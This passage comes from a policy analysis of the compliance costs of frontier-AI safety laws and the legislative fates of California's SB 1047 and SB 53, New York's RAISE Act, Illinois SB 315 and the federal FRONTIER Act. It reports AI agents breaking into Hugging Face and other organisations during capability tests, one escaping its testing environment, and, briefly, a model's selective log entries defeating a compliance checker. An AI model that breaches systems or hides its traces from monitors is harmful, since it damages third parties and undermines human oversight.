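| Five duties for high-risk uses (Renda and colleagues) | €29,277 | One product that costs €170,000 to develop |
| Internal evaluation (The Future Society) | €362,500 to €644,042 | One general-purpose model, beyond existing tests |
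| External evaluation (The Future Society) | €101,162 to €410,201 | One general-purpose model |
| Documentation and quality management (The Future Society) | €360,000 | One general-purpose model |
| Cyber-incident reporting (Utility Dive) | $1.4 billion | US critical-infrastructure industries over 11 years |

An external evaluation of a model is also a smaller job than the audits that Brundage and colleagues propose, which would cover staff interviews, governance records and how a company allocates its computing power. As a rough estimate, ten auditors who each cost $500,000 a year would cost $2.5 million for six months at one developer. That is 0.5% of revenue for a company that brings in $500 million, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. So the fee is probably not the main obstacle.

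A shortage of auditors might make evaluation expensive. In 2021 Renda and colleagues found that certifiers with the right equipment and skills were in "extremely short supply", even for ordinary AI products, and warned that certification could cost much more in the early years. Brundage and colleagues want the number of frontier auditors to grow rapidly, with accreditation to maintain quality. California has only just created a process for approving independent verification organisations (outside bodies that assess AI developers or systems), and Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits from 2028.

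Audits also go out of date quickly. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding about one version of a model should not carry over to the next, and Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose six organisations can audit frontier developers, and each can do three audits a year. Together they can do 18, enough to audit nine developers twice. If each developer also releases two major models a year, and each release needs its own audit, demand doubles to 36 and half of the audits have to wait. If developers cannot release a model until its audit is finished, the shortage of auditors delays releases even when no official has objected.

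### What a delay costs

None of the estimates above includes the cost of waiting. Spending $10 million a year on evaluation and reporting would take 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, but about 0.02% for one with a run rate of $47 billion (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year).

If a law delayed each developer's next model by two weeks, and that model would bring in 10% of the developer's revenue, the larger company would lose about $180 million (two weeks of $4.7 billion a year). That is eighteen times its annual compliance bill. The smaller company would lose $1.9 million, about a fifth of its bill.

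In this example, paperwork costs about the same for companies of any size, but the cost of delay rises with revenue. The two costs are equal for a company with $2.6 billion in revenue, slightly more than Tamarack's. Under the earlier lobbying formula, a $3 million campaign that cuts a bill's chances of passing by 20 percentage points is worth only $2 million if the bill's only cost is $10 million of paperwork. If the bill also causes the $180 million delay, the same campaign is worth $38 million to the larger developer.

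The $180 million is only a rough guide to the developer's loss, because it is revenue, not profit, and some customers would simply buy two weeks later. Others might sign a long contract with a rival in the meantime, which would increase the loss, unless the law delayed the rival too. None of the loss is due to the law if the developer's own tests would have delayed the release by the same two weeks.

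California, New York and the EU all let developers decide whether to release a model. Requiring approval first could delay the release. The 1938 drug law, for example, made companies wait 60 days after submitting their evidence. At the larger developer's rates, a wait that long would cost about $770 million.

### Lawsuits, secrets and precedent

An incident report can also cost a company money after it is filed, because lawyers for an injured customer might use it to show that the company knew about a fault. In cybersecurity, companies won some protection against this. The Congressional Research Service expects reports under the 2022 law to carry safeguards against unauthorised disclosure and against use in court. Under the proposed rule, other agencies generally could not use information "obtained solely" from a report in enforcement proceedings, according to the law firm Cooley's *CISA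 opens notice and comment process on CIRCIA draft regulations*. Cooley warns that companies with several reporting duties may not get that protection. All this suggests what companies fear, but it is much weaker evidence of how often reports lead to lawsuits.

California and New York exempt AI filings from public-records requests, so a journalist cannot get Tamarack's report from the state, but the exemption alone does not stop a plaintiff from asking a court to order Tamarack to hand over its own records.

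The risk to trade secrets depends on who sees what. A short state filing reveals little, but an auditor who studies a model's internals and training methods could learn much that a rival would want to know. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, potential buyers and the security testers they hire. They suggest that only some members of an audit team should see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

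That is a good answer to the fear of leaks, but it doesn't help a company that fears embarrassment, because customers and investors may want to read the findings that would hurt its reputation. Companies are unlikely to admit to this motive. When a developer limits an evaluator's access, outsiders can find it hard to tell whether it is protecting its methods or its reputation.

The precedent a law sets could matter more than any of these. Concern about precedent partly explained DuPont's objection to a ban on CFC aerosols. Suppose a $10 million reporting law raises the chance of a later approval law from 10% to 20%, and approval would cost the larger developer $180 million. The reporting law then has an expected cost of $28 million. But a mild law can satisfy the public and reduce demand for a stricter one. If the reporting law instead lowered the chance of an approval law from 10% to 5%,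 its expected cost would be $1 million.

The best explanation for the sums that opponents have pledged may be that donors think they are deciding what kind of AI regulation the country will have in ten years. A $100 million fund makes little sense as a way to avoid filing incident reports. Illinois passed its audit requirement less than a year after California passed a disclosure-based law, which may have strengthened the donors' belief.

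### Can AI do the compliance work?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI systems will take over much of the work of compliance, including running evaluations, monitoring for incidents, and writing reports. It suggests that legislators could delay some duties until a suitable tool exists. In its example, a law against exporting models that help novices engineer pathogens would take effect once a tool could identify such models with error rates of at most 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model.

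Some frontier developers already use AI to search other models for flaws. The paper acknowledges that tests with human participants will stay expensive and that no tool can shorten a fixed waiting period. It also acknowledges that a law that takes effect only once a detection tool is available could start too late, if dangerous models arrive first.

For large developers, though, automation reduces a cost that is already small. If AI did all the internal evaluation and documentation in The Future Society's estimate for GPT-4, the developer would save about €870,000. A two-hour delay would cost the company with the $47 billion run rate about as much. Smaller developers have more to gain, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of their revenue.

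It is also unclear how far regulators could trust the results. Marino and Lane argue that companies will have to use algorithms that continuously check an AI system and repair any violations. But they say that researchers had not yet specified how such algorithms should behave or how to measure their performance, so their paper proposes goals and a test dataset. They consider it an especially serious error when a checker passes a system that breaks the rules. For instance, a tool that read only the log entries Tamarack's model had left in place would have found nothing to report.

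Cheaper testing may not save developers money for long in Europe. The EU AI Act requires evaluations to follow the state of the art, so regulators could come to expect more testing if its cost falls.

### Which duties are cheap

Incident reporting looks cheap for any developer large enough to face the penalties, even if its direct cost is many times CISA's estimate. The serious objection is that reports could expose developers to legal action. Legislators can reduce that risk by limiting how courts and agencies use the reports, as Congress did for reports of cyberattacks.

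Self-testing is cheap for a developer that already does it and can choose its own tests. If a company just above California's revenue threshold had to build a testing team, it might notice the cost, but the cost probably wouldn't threaten the business. Testing might no longer be cheap if a law prescribed particular tests, especially long trials with human participants.

There is too little evidence on outside audits to say firmly whether they are cheap for developers. A level 1 audit resembles what the leading companies already allow, and the fees are probably small compared with their revenue. At level 2, the developer gives up much of its control over what outsiders see, and it may have to wait for an auditor. Audits above level 2 aren't available yet.

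Requiring approval before release places a heavy burden on the largest developers, and existing practice does little to reduce it. A company that tests its models voluntarily still chooses when to release them, and no product or process can make up for losing that choice.

If the cost explanation is right, laws on reporting and self-testing should pass more easily than audit laws, and approval laws should almost never pass. Fear of precedent could undermine any test of this prediction, because nobody can measure that fear and an analyst could cite it to explain resistance to even the mildest bill. Analysts should accept this explanation only where letters, testimony or internal documents from before the vote show that a company was worried about precedent.

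## Did cheaper state bills pass sooner?

State bills are a first test of the prediction that cheap duties pass more easily than expensive ones. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that bind frontier developers. But the best evidence for the cost explanation comes from a bill that California rejected.

### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 exactly a year later. Democrats controlled the legislature both times, so much of what usually differs between a failed bill and a successful one was the same for these two.

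SB 1047 would mostly have regulated what developers did, while SB 53 is mostly about disclosure. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the vetoed bill would have required a developer to have a full safety protocol before it started training a model, and a way to shut the model down. Before release, the developer would have had to assess the risks and add reasonable safeguards, subject to outside auditing. The bill would also have banned releasing or using any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers.

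Suppose Tamarack's tests show that its new model gives novices real help with a biological weapon. Releasing that model could have been illegal under SB 1047. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own published framework and summarise the test results, so it allows the release if the framework does.

The bills also differed in how much a developer could have to pay. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, SB 1047 capped the penalty at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and at 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, those caps would be $20 million and $60 million. SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, however much the model cost. SB 1047 also let the attorney general sue for damages, so a developer that had failed to take reasonable care might have had to pay for harm that a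 customer did with its model.

Both bills passed the legislature comfortably. The Assembly, where a bill needs 41 votes to pass, approved SB 1047 by 48 to 16 and SB 53 by 59 to 7. The final Senate votes were 30 to 9 on SB 1047 and 29 to 8 on SB 53. The committee's analyses of SB 53 also list a unanimous Senate vote of 37 to 0, but that vote was on an earlier version about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener didn't add the transparency duties until July 2025.

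SB 1047 passed the legislature despite its high cost and opposition from some of the richest companies in California. The cost may have lost the bill some votes in the Assembly, but Wiener had more than he needed. The governor then vetoed it, and the legislature had not overridden a veto in more than forty years.

The expensive bill, California's SB 1047, failed in one legislative session, and the much cheaper SB 53 passed in the next. Measured in days, though, the cheaper bill was slower, taking 248 days to get from introduction to the Assembly's vote, compared with 203 for SB 1047. But California's legislature finishes at the end of August in even-numbered years and in mid-September in odd-numbered ones, and the governor decides on most important bills in the weeks that follow, so both decisions would have come in early autumn whatever the bills contained. The count also depends on the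 starting date. SB 53 became law 83 days after its first version with transparency duties, dated 8 July 2025, but 600 days after SB 1047 was introduced.

### What opponents won in the summer of 2025

SB 53 changed substantially between July and September, and those changes are the most direct evidence of how much cost mattered. At the July hearing, the committee strengthened the bill by adding annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, and by requiring developers to disclose whether they could shut a model down. It also limited the main duties to companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

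By 11 September, legislators had dropped or weakened much of this "to address opposition concerns" (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). They removed the audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead of publishing their assessments of risks from models they use internally, developers would send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

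Some less visible edits affected incident reporting. In July, any theft of a model's weights was a critical safety incident, but by September it counted only if somebody died or was injured. The July text treated a model that merely assisted a cyberattack as having a dangerous capability, while the September definition of catastrophic risk covers only attacks with no meaningful human oversight. The July text would also have required developers to disclose how much time outside testers had with a model and what limits the company had placed on them, but the final law requires them to disclose only the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. One change broadened the definition of catastrophic risk by lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50.

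These concessions changed few formal positions. In both July and September, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations opposed it unless legislators amended it. The committee warned that some organisations might not have had time to update their positions, since the last amendments were days old.

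Individual companies' positions had shifted further since 2024. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047. Anthropic had asked for changes to that bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, without endorsing it. In September 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53, and the committee listed no AI developer among the opponents. UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* cites a Politico report that the law came out of months of intense discussions with the industry, including Meta, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Since these companies had helped negotiate the text, it is not surprising that they were not among the listed opponents.

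Anthropic seems to have supported disclosure willingly. Its chief executive had been calling for a transparency law since June, before SB 53 included transparency requirements. The company endorsed the bill after the amendments, which looks like a concession under the earlier test, and the removal of audits may have made its decision easier.

### New York's law, signed and then rewritten

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, 58 to 1 in the Senate and 119 to 22 in the Assembly. Like SB 1047, the bill prohibited the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

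Governor Kathy Hochul didn't act on the bill for six months. New York's governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it in the next session, and Hochul did so in December. The amendments she signed in March 2026 removed the ban on risky releases, adopted much of California's wording, and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

The scope also changed. A start-up that had raised $2 billion, spent $300 million on training and sold nothing yet would have been a large developer under the June text, which counted spending. It wouldn't be one under the final law, which uses California's threshold of $500 million in revenue, so the main duties wouldn't apply to it, however powerful its model was.

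New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, although California allows 15 days. That fits the earlier estimate that incident reports cost little. If fast reporting had been a serious burden, companies that were winning a 90% cut in penalties would presumably have tried to extend the deadline too. But New York also adopted California's list of incidents, so the short deadline now applies to fewer events than under the June text, which could count theft of model weights even without an injury. The final law is not weaker in every respect, since New York also created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers.

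| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold for the main duties | $100 million to train the model | $100 million revenue | $500 million revenue | $100 million in training costs | $500 million revenue |
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
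| Maximum penalty | 10% of training cost, then 30% | $10 million | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Position of industry | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed | Trade groups opposed or sought changes | The same trade groups, with Anthropic in favour | Technology investors and trade groups opposed | Opponents had won lower penalties and a narrower scope |

In both states, large majorities of legislators voted for a ban on unreasonably risky releases, but the ban did not become law because of the governor. The lobbying formula uses a single probability for a bill's passage. For these bills, it would be more accurate to multiply the probability that the legislature passes the bill by the probability that the governor signs it. If a campaign lowers the first from 90% to 85% and the second from 80% to 40%, the bill's overall chance falls from 72% to 34%,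 almost entirely because the governor is less likely to sign.

It is less clear why governors would be more sensitive to cost than legislators. A governor is held responsible for the whole state's economy, and one with national ambitions needs donors in several states. Legislators may also be more willing to vote for a strict bill when they expect the governor to soften it. If so, the lopsided votes in the California and New York legislatures overstate support for the strict versions.

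### Audits in Illinois and registers in California

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which includes the audit duty that California's legislators dropped in September 2025. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the law requires large frontier developers to have their catastrophic-risk assessments independently audited every year, starting in 2028. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the frontier companies, but the law names no authority to approve them.

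This is hard to explain by cost, because the loss of control and the shortage of auditors that make audits more burdensome than self-testing still existed in July 2026. Illinois also gave companies only about a year and a half to prepare for a similar duty, compared with more than four years under California's abandoned clause.

The dates also fit poorly with the attention view. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents became public on 16 July 2026, and Illinois's legislature normally finishes its regular session at the end of May. The legislators had probably voted before then, although the governor may have known about the attack when he signed.

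Two California laws from September 2026 sound similar to the Illinois law but require much less of developers. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate independent verification organisations, which must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues stress that no developer has to hire one. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029, but it doesn't affect developers that never buy an audit.

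Other states have mostly taken the voluntary approach too. Virginia passed a law in April 2026 that asks a state commission to study whether verification organisations would be useful. In May Connecticut set up a pilot programme in which up to five approved organisations assess AI systems against state standards. A company that passes can use the result to defend itself in civil cases, so the law may save some companies more than it costs them. An Ohio bill would let the attorney general license verification organisations and revoke a licence if an organisation lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The bill was still pending in October 2026, ten months after its introduction.

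Most of the newer laws on verification are therefore cheap for developers, which fits the cost explanation, but they did not pass especially fast. SB 813 and AB 1405 were introduced in February 2025, and each took about 19 months to become law, roughly twice as long as SB 53. When a bill requires nothing of developers, many legislators may be "bystanders", in Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's term, with little reason to hurry.

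The costs in the next table are rough judgements based on the previous section. The table treats the veto of SB 1047 as the event that prompted every later bill, though it may not have prompted all of them equally. Illinois numbers its bills over a two-year term that began in January 2025, so SB 315 cannot be older than that.

| Bill | Duty on frontier developers | Likely cost | Months from introduction to decision | Months from the 2024 veto to decision | Months from signature to the main duty | Outcome |
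|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Tests, safeguards, audits and limits on release | High | 8 | – | – | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Published framework, test summaries and incident reports | Low | 9 | 12 | 3 | Signed September 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, with 72-hour reports | Low | 9 | 15 | 12 | Signed December 2025, amended March 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual outside audits | Moderate | At most about 18 | 22 | About 17 | Enacted July 2026 |
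| SB 813 | None | Close to zero | 19 | 24 | About 15, for verification organisations | Enacted September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | None, unless the developer sells audits | Close to zero | 19 | 24 | About 27, for auditors | Enacted September 2026 |

Among these bills, the cheaper ones did not pass sooner. The two laws that require nothing of developers passed last. Cost is a better guide to which duties became law. No state enacted limits on release, and the only law mandating audits gave companies well over a year to prepare.

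### What larger samples show

Six bills are too few to establish much, but UC Davis researchers have classified 1,116 AI bills introduced in state legislatures between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 175 had become law, or about 16%. The preliminary median time to enactment was ten months, with a range from four months to more than 18. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each took about nine months, so these laws on frontier developers were not unusually slow, even though companies with far more money than most lobbied on them. However, the median leaves out bills that failed or are still pending, and it mixes safety mandates with bills on funding and economic development.

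The sample also depends heavily on someone reading the bills. The researchers started with the National Conference of State Legislatures' database and removed nearly 400 of about 1,500 entries because they had nothing to do with AI.

In *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, Khan, Akengin and colleagues analysed 1,419 state bills from 2017 to 2026, using a two-stage model to estimate what gets a bill to a floor vote and what then turns it into law. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote, and agreement between the parties was the decisive factor in enactment. They also found that states enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate. According to *From Proposals to Enactment*, only 4.23% of AI bills in Congress reached any final outcome, including outcomes other than becoming law.

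SB 1047 and the RAISE Act don't fit this pattern well. Both got through committee and then met resistance from a governor of the sponsor's own party. The parties also seem able to agree on a bill without sponsoring it jointly. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) reports that only 32% of the AI laws enacted in 2025, and 31% of those in 2026, had sponsors from both parties. Where one party controls the whole state government, as Democrats did in California, New York and Illinois, a bill can pass without the other party's support.

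An older study, *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024), examines the years in which states adopted AI laws instead of looking at individual bills. Its data cover 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27 became law. States were less likely to adopt an AI law when unemployment or inflation was high, perhaps because legislators did not want to seem preoccupied with AI while voters worried about jobs. There was weak evidence, significant only at the 10% level, that states with larger economies and those under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt one.

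None of their variables measures what a bill would cost companies. A law that funds university research on AI counts the same as one that restricts insurers' algorithms. In a separate analysis of how individual legislators voted, they did separate out consumer protection bills, and found that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support them. Such bills probably tend to cost companies more, but many cost very little.

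The two studies also disagree about whether states copy their neighbours. Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect when a neighbouring state had adopted an AI law, while UC Davis found that neighbours' laws predicted a state's own. The later data cover a period with many more laws to copy. Proximity may be the wrong measure for laws on frontier developers, since New York copied California from across the country.

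The closest thing to a test of whether cheaper bills passed sooner is a Brookings Institution study by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026). *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* sorted 386 bills from 2025 by theme. Of the 114 bills on "responsible governance", which mostly concern how governments organise their own work, 44 (38.6%) had passed by October 2025. Of those on transparency and trust, 15.5% had passed and 80% were still active. Bills on the protection of individuals did worst.

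The cost explanation would predict this, because reorganising government costs companies nothing. Denford and colleagues offer a different reason, that building institutions provokes little ideological resistance. Their data can't show which explanation is right, since the bills that cost companies least are often the ones legislators find least controversial.

Denford and colleagues also looked for combinations of state characteristics that went with failure to pass AI bills. One combination was being rich and Democratic-leaning, and they speculate that powerful technology companies in such states persuade legislators to stall. States with a weak business environment also tended not to pass AI bills, while fewer bills failed in states with a strong one. They suggest that companies in states with strong business environments supply expertise and help improve bills. If both suggestions are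 right, industry blocks some AI laws and helps write others, which is roughly what happened with SB 1047 and SB 53. But the method describes states, so it cannot show what any company did about any bill.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, suggests why stronger duties might meet more resistance even if nobody calculates their cost. The study surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and examined four debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early AI bills often had support from both parties because neither party owned the issue. That support weakened as lobbying became better coordinated and proposals moved from mild measures to stronger ones. So an expensive bill may fail because it divides the parties, and a researcher who saw only the cost and the result would attribute the failure to company opposition. But the survey had a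 response rate of about 2%, and all four debates ended in a law, so the study can't show what makes bills fail.

*GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems forecast policy decisions, covers 48 real decisions from 2023 to 2025 and is unusual in recording both industry cost and public salience. In its examples, a ban on scam calls with AI-generated voices has low cost and a salience of 0.80, while a binding law on frontier models has high cost and a salience of 0.40. If low-cost measures are also the more salient ones, as in these examples, either factor could explain why they pass.

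A better study would include failed and pending bills and measure the cost of complying with each bill as introduced. It would also need a large sample. If 20% of cheap bills and 10% of expensive ones passed, a researcher would need about 200 bills of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Far fewer bills than that cover frontier developers, so the sample would have to include other AI bills with real compliance costs, such as those on hiring software or insurance.

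### Why did SB 53 succeed?

At least three things changed between Newsom's veto and his signature. The duties became much cheaper to comply with, an expert group he had convened published its advice, and AI systems improved for another year.

His veto message is a poor guide to which of these mattered. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He then signed SB 53, which has a far lower maximum penalty. He also criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest and most expensive models, saying smaller ones might be just as dangerous. SB 53 has the same computing threshold and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties, so that objection applied to it at least as strongly.

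The lower cost is the most obvious difference between the bills, and legislators removed duties in the September amendments in response to opponents. Even so, Newsom might have signed the July version. The sponsors may have conceded more than they had to because they had already lost once. No one outside the negotiations can tell how much of the $9 million cut in the maximum penalty was necessary.

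The timing supports the view that the expert report helped the bill pass. Newsom had said that he wanted rules informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. His working group published its final report in June 2025, and Wiener added the transparency duties within weeks. Vetoing a bill that followed advice he had requested would have embarrassed the governor, and the report gave him a way to explain why he was signing this bill when he had not signed the last one.

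But cost and the report's advice conflicted on one important question, whether to require audits, and the cheaper option won. The July committee added audits to carry out the working group's recommendations on third-party assessment, but seven weeks later they had been removed from the bill. The report had not changed, and AI had not changed much. Someone who believes the report was influential could answer that it recommended outside assessment in general and did not insist on compulsory annual audits. Even so, this is the best evidence in the case because it compares two versions of the same bill from a single summer.

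Progress in AI probably made people take the risks more seriously. In May and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a system with stricter safeguards because they could not rule out that it would help people make biological weapons. Still, if growing alarm had been the main cause, SB 53 should have been stricter than SB 1047, or at least have become stricter over the summer. Most legislators had also voted for the tougher bill a year earlier. The extra year may have helped partly by making compliance cheaper, because by 2025 more companies had published safety frameworks and would have had less to do under a law that required one.

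The most plausible explanation seems to be that the report made a new bill easy for Newsom to accept, while industry opposition limited what that bill could require. If so, cost was important, but it mainly affected the law's content. This explanation covers only one governor's decision, and other explanations would fit nearly as well.

A bill requiring large developers in California to hire a verification organisation designated under SB 813 would better separate these causes. It would have general support from the 2025 report and follow several more years of AI progress, but it would cost developers more than SB 53. If it passed about as easily as SB 53, low cost could not have been essential. If it failed while cheaper AI bills kept passing, the cost explanation would look considerably stronger.

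There are two complications. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a different governor would decide, and a veto might only show that the new governor dislikes regulation. The bill should also come up for a vote before 2028, because verification organisations are supposed to have their designations by then, and audits may have become cheap if there are plenty of auditors.

Separating the report's influence from that of AI progress would require putting the same bill before legislatures in states where no governor had commissioned such advice. The Illinois case suggests that audit requirements can pass elsewhere, but a single state could easily be an exception. Congress or the courts could also cut this comparison short by displacing state laws.

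## Did the incidents of 2026 move Congress?

Congress could replace the state laws with a federal law, and in 2026 all three views gave some reason to expect it would. OpenAI's agents had hacked another company, most Americans wanted safety rules, several leading developers were asking for federal regulation, and some of the proposed duties looked cheap. Yet as of late November, none of the federal proposals had become law, according to *United States*, a survey of frontier AI rules by the lawyer Tam.

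### The breach as a focusing event

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, in incidents dating back to April.

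The attack on Hugging Face fits most of Birkland's definition of a focusing event. It was sudden and unusual, it suggested that worse could follow, and the public learned of it within days. But it had no victims whom a legislator could name. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the leading labs' recently disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The Equifax breach is a closer parallel than thalidomide, and it led Congress to require free credit freezes but not to create a general reporting duty.

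Legislators used the attack at once. On 23 July six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill on evaluation and incident reporting. One of them, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week" in the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. But most of the bill's main ideas were already in a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released on 4 June. As Kingdon would expect, the attack gave the sponsors a new argument for an existing proposal.

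The disclosures kept members of Congress discussing the subject for some weeks. After Anthropic's disclosure, Trahan called for hearings and wrote that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", according to CFO Dive. In September two House members cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act. WLRN describes the bill as a request for federal guidelines on controlling AI agents, which is not a mandate. That month 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Johnson had already said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

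The attack also exposed a gap in the state laws. California counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI may have had no duty under California law to report the best-known AI incident of the year. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors left the death or injury condition out of their summary of what developers must report.

### What the bills would require

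Two of the main bills predate the attack. In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*, the bill would require developers of advanced systems to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and to hand over source code, training data and model weights if the department asked. They could not deploy a system until they had shown that it complied. This is close to requiring approval before release, which earlier looked like the most expensive duty.

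Moran's June 2026 AI Incident Reporting Act concerns reporting, the duty that looked least burdensome. If a light burden were enough to move a bill quickly, a bill on reporting alone should have been among the first to pass.

The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, it applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in California's law, but sorts developers partly by what they spend. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. Tamarack, with $2 billion in revenue, would be "large" if it had spent $3 billion on development. A start-up with $60 million in revenue and the same spending would be too, although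 California's law exempts it from most duties.

Tamarack would have to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce, and pay for an independent compliance audit every year. A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, which could see unredacted records at any time. If that organisation decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development or use.

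| Proposal | Main duties | Enforcement | Effect on state laws | Stage by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill, September 2025 | Join a federal testing programme and supply information on request | No deployment until the developer shows compliance | None reported | Introduced, not law |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Framework, risk summaries, incident reports and annual audits, with continuing outside assessment for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day, and up to $10 million for defying an emergency order | Bars new state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | In committee |
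| FRONTIER redraft, November 2026 | Wider incident reporting, plus disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models | Full text not yet released | Overrides only weaker state laws | Summary released |
| Anthropic's draft, November 2026 | Testing, safety plans, incident reports and regular outside review | A federal judge may halt a model at the government's request | Overrides some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | Shared privately with members of Congress |

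The paperwork for these duties is probably cheap, but enforcement can be expensive. Under the FRONTIER Act, a violation that lasts 30 days could cost a developer $30 million, compared with $1 million in California. An emergency order could cost far more. The first order can last 45 days, and at the rates in the earlier example, the developer with the $47 billion run rate would lose about $580 million if its next model were delayed that long. Such orders should be rare. If the developer puts the chance of one at 1%, the expected cost is about $6 million, which it could absorb, but it may also fear that a later administration would use the power more freely.

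Anthropic's draft covers many of the same duties but limits the power to halt a model. Baker Botts reports that the Department of Commerce could have a model halted only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. No other agency could suspend a model.

At the end of November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists his proposals, including risk assessments before training, government authority to block unsafe models, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. By the earlier test, a company that asks for a burdensome duty sponsors have not demanded looks like a willing supporter. Anthropic may also be acting partly out of self-interest. It said it had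 already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and a mandatory wait would slow its rivals too. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat with a bill to ban "superintelligent" AI, thought the proposals did not go far enough.

### Why no mandate reached a vote

By mid-September the FRONTIER Act had not had a hearing, and no AI safety mandate had reached the House floor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records nothing after 23 July, when the House referred the bill to two committees. Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a December floor vote on a package that included the bill (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It is unclear whether the hearing took place. At the end of November Trahan was still rewriting the bill.

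The election calendar explains part of the delay. Members left for the summer within about a week of the bill's introduction, and in September the House met for only a few days before leaving until after the midterm elections.

Congress did act on other issues. In September, senators introduced a bill to speed up permits for energy projects and other infrastructure. The bill was nearly 500 pages long, amended several major environmental laws and had opponents in both parties. HPPR's *Energy permitting overhaul headed to Trump means faster reviews* (2026) reports that the Senate passed it by 62 to 33 on 19 November and the House by 249 to 176 on 1 December. Congress could therefore pass a long, disputed bill in about three months, during an election season, when the president wanted to sign it.

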